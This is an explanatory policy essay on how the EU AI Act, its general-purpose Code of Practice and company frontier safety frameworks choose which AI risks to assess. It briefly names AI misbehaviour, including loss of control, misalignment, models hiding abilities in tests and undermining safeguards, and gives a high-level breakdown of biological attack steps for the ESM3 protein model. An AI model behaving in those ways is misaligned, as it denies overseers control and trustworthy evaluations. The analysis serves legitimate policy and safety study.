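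Before the first use, the deployer must describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long. It must identify the people and groups likely to be affected and the specific harms they may suffer. It must also describe the human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority but doesn't have to wait for approval.

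The FRIA is broader than the other assessments in two respects. First, it covers anyone likely to be affected, so a welfare office using AI to decide on a mother's benefits would have to consider her children even if it held no data on them. Second, Article 27 has no equivalent of the filter in Article 9(3), so the deployer has to describe a serious risk even if the developer could do nothing about it.

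The FRIA still covers one organisation's use of one system. The deployer relies partly on information from the provider, so a risk that the provider overlooked may be missing from the FRIA too. The article also exempts all critical infrastructure, so an electricity operator doesn't have to do a FRIA, even if it is publicly owned.

Many deployers will already have a DPIA to draw on. One comparison of the two laws found that 22 of the 25 conditions in Annex III also require a DPIA. The original Article 27 said the FRIA would "complement" the DPIA. Since July 2026, the deployer may instead refer to the relevant parts of its DPIA or copy them into the FRIA, and the EU's AI Office must produce a template that allows this.

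This saves work, but deployers may copy the DPIA's narrower scope along with its text. They are allowed to reuse the DPIA only where it already meets an obligation under Article 27, and an analysis of harm to data subjects doesn't meet the obligation to consider everyone else. A hurried official filling in a template might not notice that the DPIA leaves those people out.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a journal article on deployers' duties, argues that the FRIA is a minimum, so national authorities can examine a system more rigorously before they use it. The duties on providers are fully harmonised, so a country can't add to them. If this is right, a government worried about what Article 9 leaves out would have to address it through the organisations that use AI systems, not the companies that sell them.

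### One program on forty grids

A hypothetical company sells AI control software to 40 electricity operators across Europe. The software monitors power lines and, when it predicts an overload, disconnects some lines to protect the rest. Because it directly protects the infrastructure, it is probably a safety component, which would make it a high-risk system wherever the operator is a designated critical entity.

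Suppose the software has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious outage at any one operator in a given year, and that such an outage costs €50m. All 40 operators run the same program, so a single fault could cause outages at all of them at the same time. For example, an update might make the program misread a rare pattern, such as the surge in demand on an extremely hot afternoon. If the failures were independent, the chance of all 40 happening in the same year would be 0.001^40, which is effectively zero.

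Reliability engineers sometimes describe this with a number β, the share of failures that come from a common cause. If each common fault disables every copy, then

P(all fail together) ≈ β × p

where p is the chance of failure at one operator. Suppose a simultaneous failure would cost €50bn, far more than 40 separate outages, because operators would have no working neighbours to help them restart.

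| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance of failure at any one operator | Chance that all fail together | Expected yearly loss from separate outages | Expected yearly loss from a joint outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | €1.98m | €0.5m |
| 5% | 0.1% | 1 in 20,000 | €1.9m | €2.5m |
| 20% | 0.1% | 1 in 5,000 | €1.6m | €10m |

The second column doesn't change. Someone who examines the software at one operator will find the same reliability whether the joint outage is a minor part of the danger or most of it. Every check could therefore end with a pass:

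- The provider assesses the software as a single operator would use it, and judges a 0.1% chance of a €50m outage to be acceptable.
- In the conformity assessment, the provider confirms that it has followed its own procedures and met its own thresholds. No notified body takes part.
- Each operator tests its copy and prepares a fallback, which is to import power from its neighbours. The neighbours run the same software.
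- If the software uses data from household meters, an operator may need a DPIA, but that will be about customers' privacy and other harm from the use of their data.
- Nobody has to do a FRIA, because critical infrastructure is exempt.

The Act doesn't clearly exclude the shared fault. Article 9 covers the risks that the system "can pose", and the Act's preamble mentions risks from the interaction between a system and its environment, which could include neighbouring grids. The provider can also address the fault by sending updates to a few operators first or by including a simpler backup that doesn't use the same model. Article 9(3) therefore hardly justifies ignoring the fault altogether. It could more easily justify ignoring the concentration of the market, because changing the software can't change the fact that 40 operators bought it. The provider is also unlikely to regard its own sales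 as a hazard.

Other provisions may catch the problem later. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to faults in the system or its environment, and mentions backups as one way to do this. Article 72, included in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law, requires the provider to monitor its product after sale. Where relevant, the provider must also monitor how the product interacts with other AI systems. If two operators had small outages of the same kind, this monitoring should reveal the pattern. The provider must also report serious incidents, and has at most two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

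The most useful provision may be Article 82. If a market surveillance authority finds that a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests, it can order the provider to address the risk. It can do this even if the provider's own assessment didn't have to cover that risk. But the authority first has to notice the risk, and with 40 operators in several countries, each regulator may see only part of the software's use. Monitoring and incident reports also work best for faults that give some warning, and they come too late if the first visible failure is the joint one.

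### Lists or calculations

The electricity case illustrates a broader criticism of the Act, that it classifies systems by their use instead of by the danger they pose in practice. In *Taking AI Risks Seriously* (2023), written before the Act's text was final, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues argue that risk categories based on broad fields of application are static and may misjudge the size of a risk, since two systems in the same field can be very different. They propose assessing specific scenarios instead, using a model from climate change research. The model considers the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, how well people can respond, and how these factors interact.

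This approach would suit the control software. The hazard is the faulty update, the exposure is 40 grids instead of one, and the response is poor because neighbouring grids have failed too. An assessor who recorded all three would be unlikely to miss the joint outage.

Defenders of a fixed list usually reply that it gives legal certainty. A company can read Annex III and know roughly whether its system counts as high-risk before it spends money on development, while a risk calculation depends on assumptions that the company and the regulator may dispute for years. The Commission can also add a new use to the list if it proves as risky as those already on it.

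Gasiola and colleagues give another reason to be careful with calculations. Providers who choose the method or apply it themselves can engage in "risk hacking", adjusting the measurements until the system falls into a lower category. Gasiola and colleagues would still like risk to be quantified, but with severity considered first, so that a low probability can't easily offset a grave harm. Their warning also applies to the present Act, since Article 6(3) already allows providers to take their own systems off the high-risk list.

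The two approaches could be combined. A list could still determine who must carry out an assessment, which is where certainty matters most, and the assessment could require scenarios, including at least one in which every copy fails together. The trigger would be no less predictable, but assessments would cost more, and providers already find the duties heavy. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems.

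### What the 2026 Regulation changed

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them, partly because the standards were late. The rules for uses listed in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028.

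The changes were mostly about timing, and Raposo calls them "more cosmetic than real". That is largely accurate for the uses in Annex III. The Regulation did not change the Annex III list, Article 9 or the assessment procedures in Annexes VI and VII, but it did change the definition of a safety component and the relationship between the FRIA and the DPIA.

The changes went further for products. The Regulation took machinery out of the main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machinery by August 2028. For other products, the Commission can limit specific AI Act duties, including those in Article 9, where the product's own safety law protects people at least as well. The legislators promised to maintain the level of protection in both cases, but whether they do will depend on rules that the Commission has yet to adopt. A product safety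 law might offer equal protection against injury without covering discrimination.

The postponement also affects which systems must comply, because those already on the market before the rules apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so one sale before the rules apply also exempts later sales of the same design. If the company in the example sold its control software to one private operator in November 2027, it could sell the same version to other private operators in 2028 without a conformity assessment. It would lose the exemption if it significantly changed the design, which most AI companies would probably want to do before long.

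## Which risks are listed: systemic risk in general-purpose models

The AI Act's other assessment duty falls on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. It already applies, unlike the duties on high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed. It deals with catastrophic risks directly, and most of the controversy has been about whether companies must also examine more ordinary harms, such as discrimination.

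### The definition and the trigger

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the models. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as models improve.

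The trigger uses the same term. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model falls under the duty if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Engineers usually estimate this number as

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of data it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just pass the threshold. A company can work this out before it has tested the model for any danger.

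A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities, and the Commission decides whether the argument holds (EY, 2025). The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model that falls below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include a model's size, its reach and the kinds of data it handles.

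According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the threshold is a starting point and should change with the technology. The experts who led the drafting of the Act's code of practice fear that it will soon cover too many models. In a statement reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written for about 5 to 15 providers, but that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years.

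Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

### The Code of Practice step by step

Article 55 doesn't say how to do the assessment. The main guidance is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary. Companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, and following the Code isn't conclusive proof that they do.

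A signatory must complete a full assessment at least before it puts a model on the market. It starts by identifying the risks, four of which are compulsory for everyone:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents**, for example because the model makes it much easier to design or obtain a weapon.
- **Loss of control**, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
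- **Cyber offence**, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation**, meaning the use of persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. It then analyses the risk, starting with information that doesn't depend on the model, such as past incidents, forecasts and expert interviews. It tests the model, partly with open-ended experiments that could reveal unexpected behaviour. It also maps the routes from the model to the harm, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The estimate may be a number or a label such as "moderate" or "unlikely", and the company doesn't have to say what probability "unlikely" stands for.

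The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four risks, it defines tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. It adds a safety margin because tests may miss some of what the model can do and users may get around the safeguards. If a risk isn't acceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. The Code sets no maximum probability or death toll, so each company chooses its own limits and has to justify them.

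The company reports all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. It includes the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. It is due by the day of release, although a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and finish the rest within 15 more working days. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report at least every six months.

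A model that is no more dangerous than an earlier "safe reference model" is exempt from some requirements. For example, the company doesn't have to give outside evaluators access to the new model after release. The earlier model must either have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published, so it may never have been assessed under the Code. The company must also know enough about the earlier model and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

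### The duty to look for other risks

Signatories must also list risks beyond the compulsory four that the model might create for public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, failures of critical infrastructure, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to the environment or to democratic processes, and concentration of power. Signatories then decide which risks on their list are systemic, considering factors such as how fast each harm could spread and how hard it would be to reverse. The systemic risks go through the same analysis as the compulsory four.

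Companies that have signed the code of practice, at least, must search for systemic risks, and the AI Office can check that they did because their reports must describe how they searched. They have much more leeway in deciding whether they found any, since each company makes the first judgement on whether a risk meets the definition. To count, a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A company could record that it considered discrimination in hiring and found its new model no more biased than older ones. It would then have followed the procedure, so the AI Office would have to dispute its reading of the definition rather than point to a missing step.

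The Code limits a company's discretion over the list. It instructs signatories to resolve doubts in good faith, considering the probability and severity of the harm, and endorses the precautionary principle where the science is incomplete. A company would find it hard to defend dismissing every example without giving reasons. But even a listed risk can be treated more loosely, since the company may replace the measurable tiers with other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk.

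A company that hasn't signed the Code must still comply with Article 55, which covers every systemic risk, not just the four the Code singles out. So the law is broader than the part of the Code that is easiest to enforce.

### How rights risks moved between drafts

The drafters produced three drafts before the final text. Critics worried from the start that a short list would draw attention away from other risks. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, objected that providers would concentrate on the listed categories and neglect risks for which there was better recent evidence.

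In March 2025, the third draft cut the compulsory list to the current four risks. Tech Policy Press reported that discrimination had moved to an optional list, alongside privacy, child sexual abuse material and threats to democratic processes. The optional list also included major accidents and critical infrastructure, so the dispute wasn't only about rights.

Politicians who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission to complain that the draft presented mandatory duties as "entirely voluntary" (Fortune, 2025). *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter from groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19, objected that providers would now select risks instead of investigating them. It also said that outside evaluators would examine only those selected risks, so they wouldn't correct an omission.

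One of the three main answers from the drafters and their supporters was that a list close to what companies already tested for would make compliance easier. But according to the letter, only one of the company frameworks the drafters cited made a meaningful attempt to cover human rights and child sexual abuse material.

Another answer was that other laws dealt better with the optional risks. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, went through those laws one by one in CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025):

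| Law | Why it may not cover the harm |
|---|---|
| AI Act rules on high-risk systems | Many products built on a general-purpose model aren't high-risk, and few deployers have to assess fundamental rights |
| GDPR | It may not apply to a model if the provider has made it anonymous, which regulators judge case by case |
| Digital Services Act | Its risk assessments apply only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
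| Digital Markets Act | It applies only to designated "gatekeeper" companies and requires no assessment of fundamental rights |

CDT also pointed to Article 9(3), which limits the assessment by the provider of a high-risk system to risks the provider can reasonably reduce. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model can't retrain the model, so CDT argued that bias in the model would fall outside the company's assessment. This is somewhat overstated, because the company could filter the results or choose another model. But the firm that trained the model is best placed to correct the bias, and under the third draft it could have left the problem to its customers.

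The third answer, a legal one, was the strongest. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, a requirement the chairs called the core of the definition. Discrimination by AI is much older than the most advanced models. Opponents replied that the Act's preamble mentions bias and loss of privacy among the systemic risks, and that some rights risks grow with capability. CDT cited research in which larger models were better at processing African-American English but more prejudiced against its speakers.

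The final Code was a compromise. It kept the list of four risks, but it also required providers to search for the kinds of risk that had been on the optional list. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told IAPP that they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. He and other members of the Parliament also alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on assessing risk.

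### Harm that weaker models also cause

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the Act itself is at fault. The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the risk that a whole system will break down, often because one failure sets off others. A bank doesn't have to be the most sophisticated one to start a crisis. They argue that a model well behind the frontier can likewise do widespread damage, and they mention image models that produce fake nude pictures of real people.

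The dispute is about what has to be "specific" to the most advanced models. The paper considers three readings, which the table applies to some examples.

| What must be specific to advanced models | Help with biological weapons | Large-scale discrimination | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole category of risk | Excluded, because older models pose some risk too | Excluded | Excluded |
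| A significantly higher level of risk | Included if new models help attackers much more | Probably included, though the evidence is mixed | Doubtful |
| Any capability that advanced models have, even if others share it | Included | Included | Included |

They would prefer the broadest reading, but conclude that the reading based on the level of risk fits the law best. Invented facts are hard to classify under that reading. In one study they cite, GPT-3.5 invented 40% of its references and GPT-4 invented 29%. If newer models make fewer mistakes, the risk is hardly specific to them. But people may trust a better model more and check its answers less, so the total harm could still rise.

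On this reading, a risk is specific to advanced models if

p(new) × L(new) is significantly greater than p(old) × L(old)

where p is the probability of the harm and L is its size. Suppose that fraud would cost €5bn a year with the newest models and €4.9bn with older ones. The increase is only 2%, so the company might leave fraud out, yet it would have to examine a risk that rose from €10m to €100m.

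This is partly reasonable, because an assessment of a new model should concentrate on what the model adds. For similar reasons, the Code exempts a model from its protections against theft if a more capable one is already free to download. But small increases add up. A risk that grows by 10% with each of ten releases ends up about 2.6 times as large, although no single release may have added enough to count.

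This matters less for the four compulsory risks, which signatories have to examine anyway, than for a catastrophe that isn't on the list. Suppose the control software in the earlier example of 40 electricity operators were built on a general-purpose model, and the shared fault came from that model. Hacker and his co-authors would call that a systemic risk, because so many organisations depend on one model. Under the Act's definition, the model's provider could reply that an older model would have failed in the same way. The provider would have to consider critical infrastructure during its search, but could then examine it no further.

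The paper also criticises the requirement that a systemic risk have an impact on the EU market, which fits awkwardly with harm to democracy or human dignity. It suggests interpreting the requirement broadly for now and eventually removing it. Its main proposal is to define systemic risk by the scale of the harm and to state separately which companies must assess it. The Digital Services Act already works roughly this way. The number of users triggers the assessment, and a separate list sets out the risks it must cover, including those to fundamental rights and elections.

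Separating what triggers an assessment from what it must examine would address the drafters' worry about covering too many companies, since a high computing threshold could stay in place. But each assessment would take longer, and the AI Office has limited staff. The chairs wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. A short list makes it likely that someone will carefully study biological weapons, which few other laws require. The better compromise may be to keep the four listed risks and add large accidental failures, which can also be catastrophic and which the current search for risks makes fairly easy to leave out.

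### ESM3: dangerous but perhaps not general-purpose

With ESM3, a model for designing proteins, the problem is what triggers a risk assessment. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, has made versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download a version of the smallest, while the larger two are available only through the company's service, which has safety filters.

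In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the pathogen. They judge that ESM3 could make four of these steps easier, including designing the pathogen and turning it into a weapon. They base this on their own reading of the model's documentation, without experiments, and acknowledge that other researchers think current biological tools add little to the real danger.

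They reply that help with several steps compounds. In an invented example, an attacker with a 50% chance of completing each of the four steps has about a 6% chance of completing them all. If the model raises each chance to 60%, the combined chance roughly doubles, to 13%. The attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and a way to avoid detection, none of which the model provides.

An assessment would clearly have to examine this danger, since biological weapons are on the compulsory list. But Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models, which must have "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 can perform many tasks, but only with proteins. The Act's preamble suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and enough training data is general, which favours including ESM3, but the examples it gives are models that handle text, sound, images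 or video.

The Commission's non-binding guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. They give models of physical systems as an example of what isn't covered. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 probably falls outside the duty.

They put the training computation of the smallest version at 1.07 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of the threshold for systemic risk. That figure probably belongs to the largest version, because the usual formula gives only about 6 × 10^21 for the smallest, which has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens. If so, the downloadable version fails the guidelines' computing test as well as their language test, and changing the language test alone wouldn't bring it within their scope.

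Qureshi and colleagues discuss four remedies. The Commission could interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and then designate ESM3 under Article 51, since Annex XIII mentions biological sequences among the kinds of data to consider. It could revise its guidelines to include models that perform many tasks within one field. Lawmakers could amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. The EU could also add biological models to its export controls, although those wouldn't stop misuse inside the EU.

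The paper regards designation as the easiest short-term solution and proposes combining it with new guidelines. An amendment would take longer but would address the underlying problem, which is that breadth is a poor measure of danger. A model that works only with proteins may be more useful to someone making a pathogen than one with a wider range of abilities. None of these remedies would recover the copies of ESM3 that people have already downloaded.

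### Enforcement and publication

From 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand information, access models and order recalls. These powers could make the search for other risks more demanding. Signatories must record their key decisions, so the AI Office can ask why a company decided a risk wasn't systemic and test the model if it doubts the answer.

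The public has no similar right. According to CDT, the second draft encouraged companies to publish their reports with sensitive details removed, while the third required publication only where necessary. The final Code kept the third draft's approach, so signatories must publish a summary "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove commercially sensitive information. It is unclear whether any company has published the full report it gave to the AI Office. A summary must describe the results of the assessment and the safeguards in general terms, but it doesn't have to list the risks the company considered and dropped.

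## Which risks companies choose to track: frontier safety frameworks

The EU's Code of Practice lists four risks that every signatory must examine, but each company chooses which risks to list in its own frontier safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all present their frameworks as a response to severe or catastrophic harm, but OpenAI and Meta apply criteria that can exclude a catastrophic harm from the list.

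The companies don't claim that their frameworks list every danger. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks as extra scrutiny for the largest risks, on top of developers' wider risk management. A company may therefore be working to prevent a harm that its framework omits, but the thresholds at which it has promised to hold back a model won't apply to that harm.

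### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows a typical sequence:

1. OpenAI defines the harm it wants to prevent. "Severe harm" means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
2. It chooses which risks to track, using five criteria.
3. For each tracked risk, it writes a threat model, an account of how the harm could come about, and sets capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger without precedent.
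4. It tests the model, starting with automated tests. If it needs more evidence, it can add slower studies, such as laboratory work or attempts by experts to misuse the model.
5. It adds safeguards. A model at High needs them before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development too.
6. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

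For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningfully more help making a known weapon than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is more exact about one of its tests. The model attempts simple hacking puzzles, with ten tries at each. If it solves fewer than 75% of them in every category, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" for the main hacking risks and doesn't need to run more realistic tests. If each try has the same independent chance p of success, then

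chance of at least one success in ten tries = 1 − (1 − p)^10

This reaches 75% when p is about 13%, so a model that fails most of its individual attempts can still trigger further testing. Until that testing is finished, Meta treats the model as high-risk and doesn't deploy it.

Companies can track the same risk and still react at different points. All four have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic (2026) sets its threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress in AI capabilities, compared with 2018 to 2024. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If AI tripled the pace of progress, it would probably cross Anthropic's threshold but not meet OpenAI's speed test, although OpenAI would also count a superhuman research agent as Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety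 Framework* (2026) sets its first level at progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without a number. Meta has no numerical threshold for the pace either, but asks whether new capabilities could emerge faster than its staff can evaluate them.

### The current versions

OpenAI's framework, dated 15 April 2025, is the oldest of the four. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI promised a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but no new version seems to have appeared by early December, so the five criteria still apply.

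Meta published version 2 of its framework on 8 April 2026, as announced in its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The framework's four criteria are similar to OpenAI's because OpenAI drew partly on an earlier version of it. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its own framework on 17 April 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

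| Company | Harm that justifies the framework | Risks tracked | Risks named but not tracked | What starts a new round of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Nuclear and radiological weapons; long-range autonomy; self-replication; hiding abilities in tests; undermining safeguards | Any deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't address |
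| Anthropic | Catastrophic risks | Chemical and biological weapons and AI research, according to its change log | None in the change log | Risk reports cover all deployed models, with extra updates on individual models |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe" harm, with no figure | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | None, but it keeps looking for others | The first external release of a new frontier model, or a later version with a material gain in capability |
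| Meta | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control | Further loss-of-control scenarios that need more research | A newly trained model, a much larger training run, or changes that materially increase relevant capabilities |

"Misalignment" in the table means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

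Anthropic's policy has changed the most. In February 2026 the company completely rewrote it, introducing public safety goals and regular risk reports. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request an outside review of those reports. A reviewer could in principle question a report's omissions as well as its estimates.

The list of tracked risks directly affects release decisions. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches none of the capability levels "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk". Meta considers a model rated "moderate or lower" safe for broad deployment with respect to its listed outcomes, although it may also consider other factors. Leaving a harm untracked is equivalent to entering zero for it in the first section's expected-loss calculation, though nobody has estimated that it is zero.

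### What each criterion removes

Google DeepMind doesn't publish formal criteria for choosing which risks to track. It considers a wide range of risks and picks the areas where its early research suggests significant or severe harm is most likely. OpenAI and Meta set conditions and track a risk only if it meets all of them.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example of a harm it removes |
|---|---|---|
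| Plausible | A causal path to the harm; Meta also requires a scenario that it can simulate | A disaster whose steps nobody can yet describe |
| Measurable (OpenAI only) | Tests that closely track the potential for severe harm | A danger that the company can't legally or practically test |
| Severe or catastrophic | Harm on the scale in the company's definition | An attack that kills 300 people and does little economic damage |
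| Net new | An outcome that isn't achievable at that scale, by that attacker or at that cost without advanced AI | A fraud that is just as cheap and easy without AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Effects that people feel at once or have no feasible way to remedy | Damage that builds up slowly and that people can partly repair |

Only the severity criterion concerns the size of the harm. The other criteria can exclude a harm that is as large as the framework's definition requires, which creates a scope gap. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms may fail the criteria because they could "unfold gradually or be partially remediable", and it assigns those harms to other safety processes.

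Requiring a risk to meet every criterion also means that one wrong judgement can keep a real danger off the list. Suppose a risk meets all five of OpenAI's criteria, and an assessor has an independent 90% chance of judging each one correctly. The chance that the risk gets onto the list is 0.9^5, or about 59%. In practice the judgements aren't independent, since someone who takes a danger seriously will tend to decide, when in doubt, that it meets each criterion. Still, a list with five criteria will miss more real dangers than a list with two. It will also contain fewer false alarms, which is presumably why the companies want it.

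Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a risk left out for reasons other than its size. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks from its tracked list to its research list. It explained that much of the relevant knowledge is classified, that materials are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It also said it would prioritise research on nuclear risks because it expected them to be much more severe than radiological ones. OpenAI doesn't name the criterion these risks fail, but its explanation points mainly to measurability. It still trains its models to refuse requests for help with such weapons, and tests whether they do.

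To decide whether a risk is net new, OpenAI compares its models with the tools of about 2021, and Meta compares its models with a world that has no general-purpose AI. The criterion therefore doesn't let either company drop a risk because its latest model is only slightly more dangerous than the one before. Under the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, by contrast, a provider might dismiss a series of small increases one at a time.

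OpenAI considers rivals' models again when it sets safeguards. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm the facts, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that experts on AI safety and security disagreed about the 2025 changes, including this one, and that several praised OpenAI for publishing the update at all.

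### Three harms put through the filter

The risk that a model helps someone with a biological weapon easily meets OpenAI's criteria for tracking. OpenAI can describe how a model's advice could lead to an attack, and it tests models on five stages of the process, from the initial idea to the release of the agent. A novel pathogen could kill millions of people, and few novices could make even a known one with the tools available in 2021. Nobody can recall a contagious pathogen after releasing it.

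Slow loss of human control over institutions is much harder to fit into OpenAI's framework. Suppose ministries, banks and courts each hand more decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheap and usually right. Twenty years later, the people who knew how to do the work have retired, and nobody can check the decisions or take them back, even though every model followed its instructions. OpenAI can't measure this risk by testing one model, because the harm depends on how thousands of organisations use many models. The harm also fits poorly with the definition of severe harm, because the loss of self-government has no death toll or agreed monetary value.

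Whether such a loss is irremediable depends on when someone assesses it. In the fifth year, a ministry could still hire people and reverse course. By the twentieth it may be unable to, but by then it is too late to start tracking the risk. The criterion refers to harm "once realized", which favours judging the loss by its final state. On that reading, slow loss of control could meet the last criterion and still fail the one on measurability.

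Mass persuasion is a borderline case for tracking. A campaign could use a model to hold private, tailored conversations with millions of voters, which no organisation could have afforded in 2021. Researchers can measure part of the effect by testing whether conversations with the model change people's minds. The harm could be severe if a campaign provoked a war, but most campaigns would do far less damage. People can usually answer propaganda before its effects become permanent, though they can't easily rerun an election.

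| Criterion | Biological weapon | Slow loss of control over institutions | Mass persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Arguably | Yes |
| Measurable | Yes | No, from tests of a single model | Partly |
| Severe | Yes | Yes in substance, but hard to express in deaths or dollars | Sometimes |
| Net new | Yes, for novices | Probably | Yes, at that scale and cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Only in its final state | Usually not |

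These verdicts are debatable, and the companies don't apply their criteria mechanically. Meta tracks large-scale fraud, in which AI systems find victims, win their trust over long conversations and move the money. This is a form of persuasion, and the losses build up victim by victim, so it is unclear why fraud counts as instantaneous and political persuasion doesn't. Perhaps Meta thinks the money can't be recovered.

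OpenAI's decision to track self-improvement also took some flexibility. Faster AI research doesn't directly kill anyone, but OpenAI included it because a sudden acceleration could produce new dangers faster than people can find and control them, with consequences that are hard to predict. Someone could make a similar argument about institutions that hand over their decisions to AI, except that OpenAI can measure the speed of its own research.

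### Persuasion at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI included persuasion as a tracked risk in its first framework, from December 2023, and removed that risk in April 2025. It justified this by saying that its rules already prohibited people from using its products to manipulate political views, and that it investigated covert influence campaigns. It also said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content, and that persuasion didn't meet the criteria, but it didn't specify which ones.

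The point about society resembles Article 9(3) of the AI Act, which lets the provider of a high-risk system leave out risks that it can't reasonably reduce. The point is only partly convincing here, because the developer still decides how persuasive to make a model and whether to release it, even if society has to deal with most of the effects. A developer that doesn't measure persuasion has less information for both decisions.

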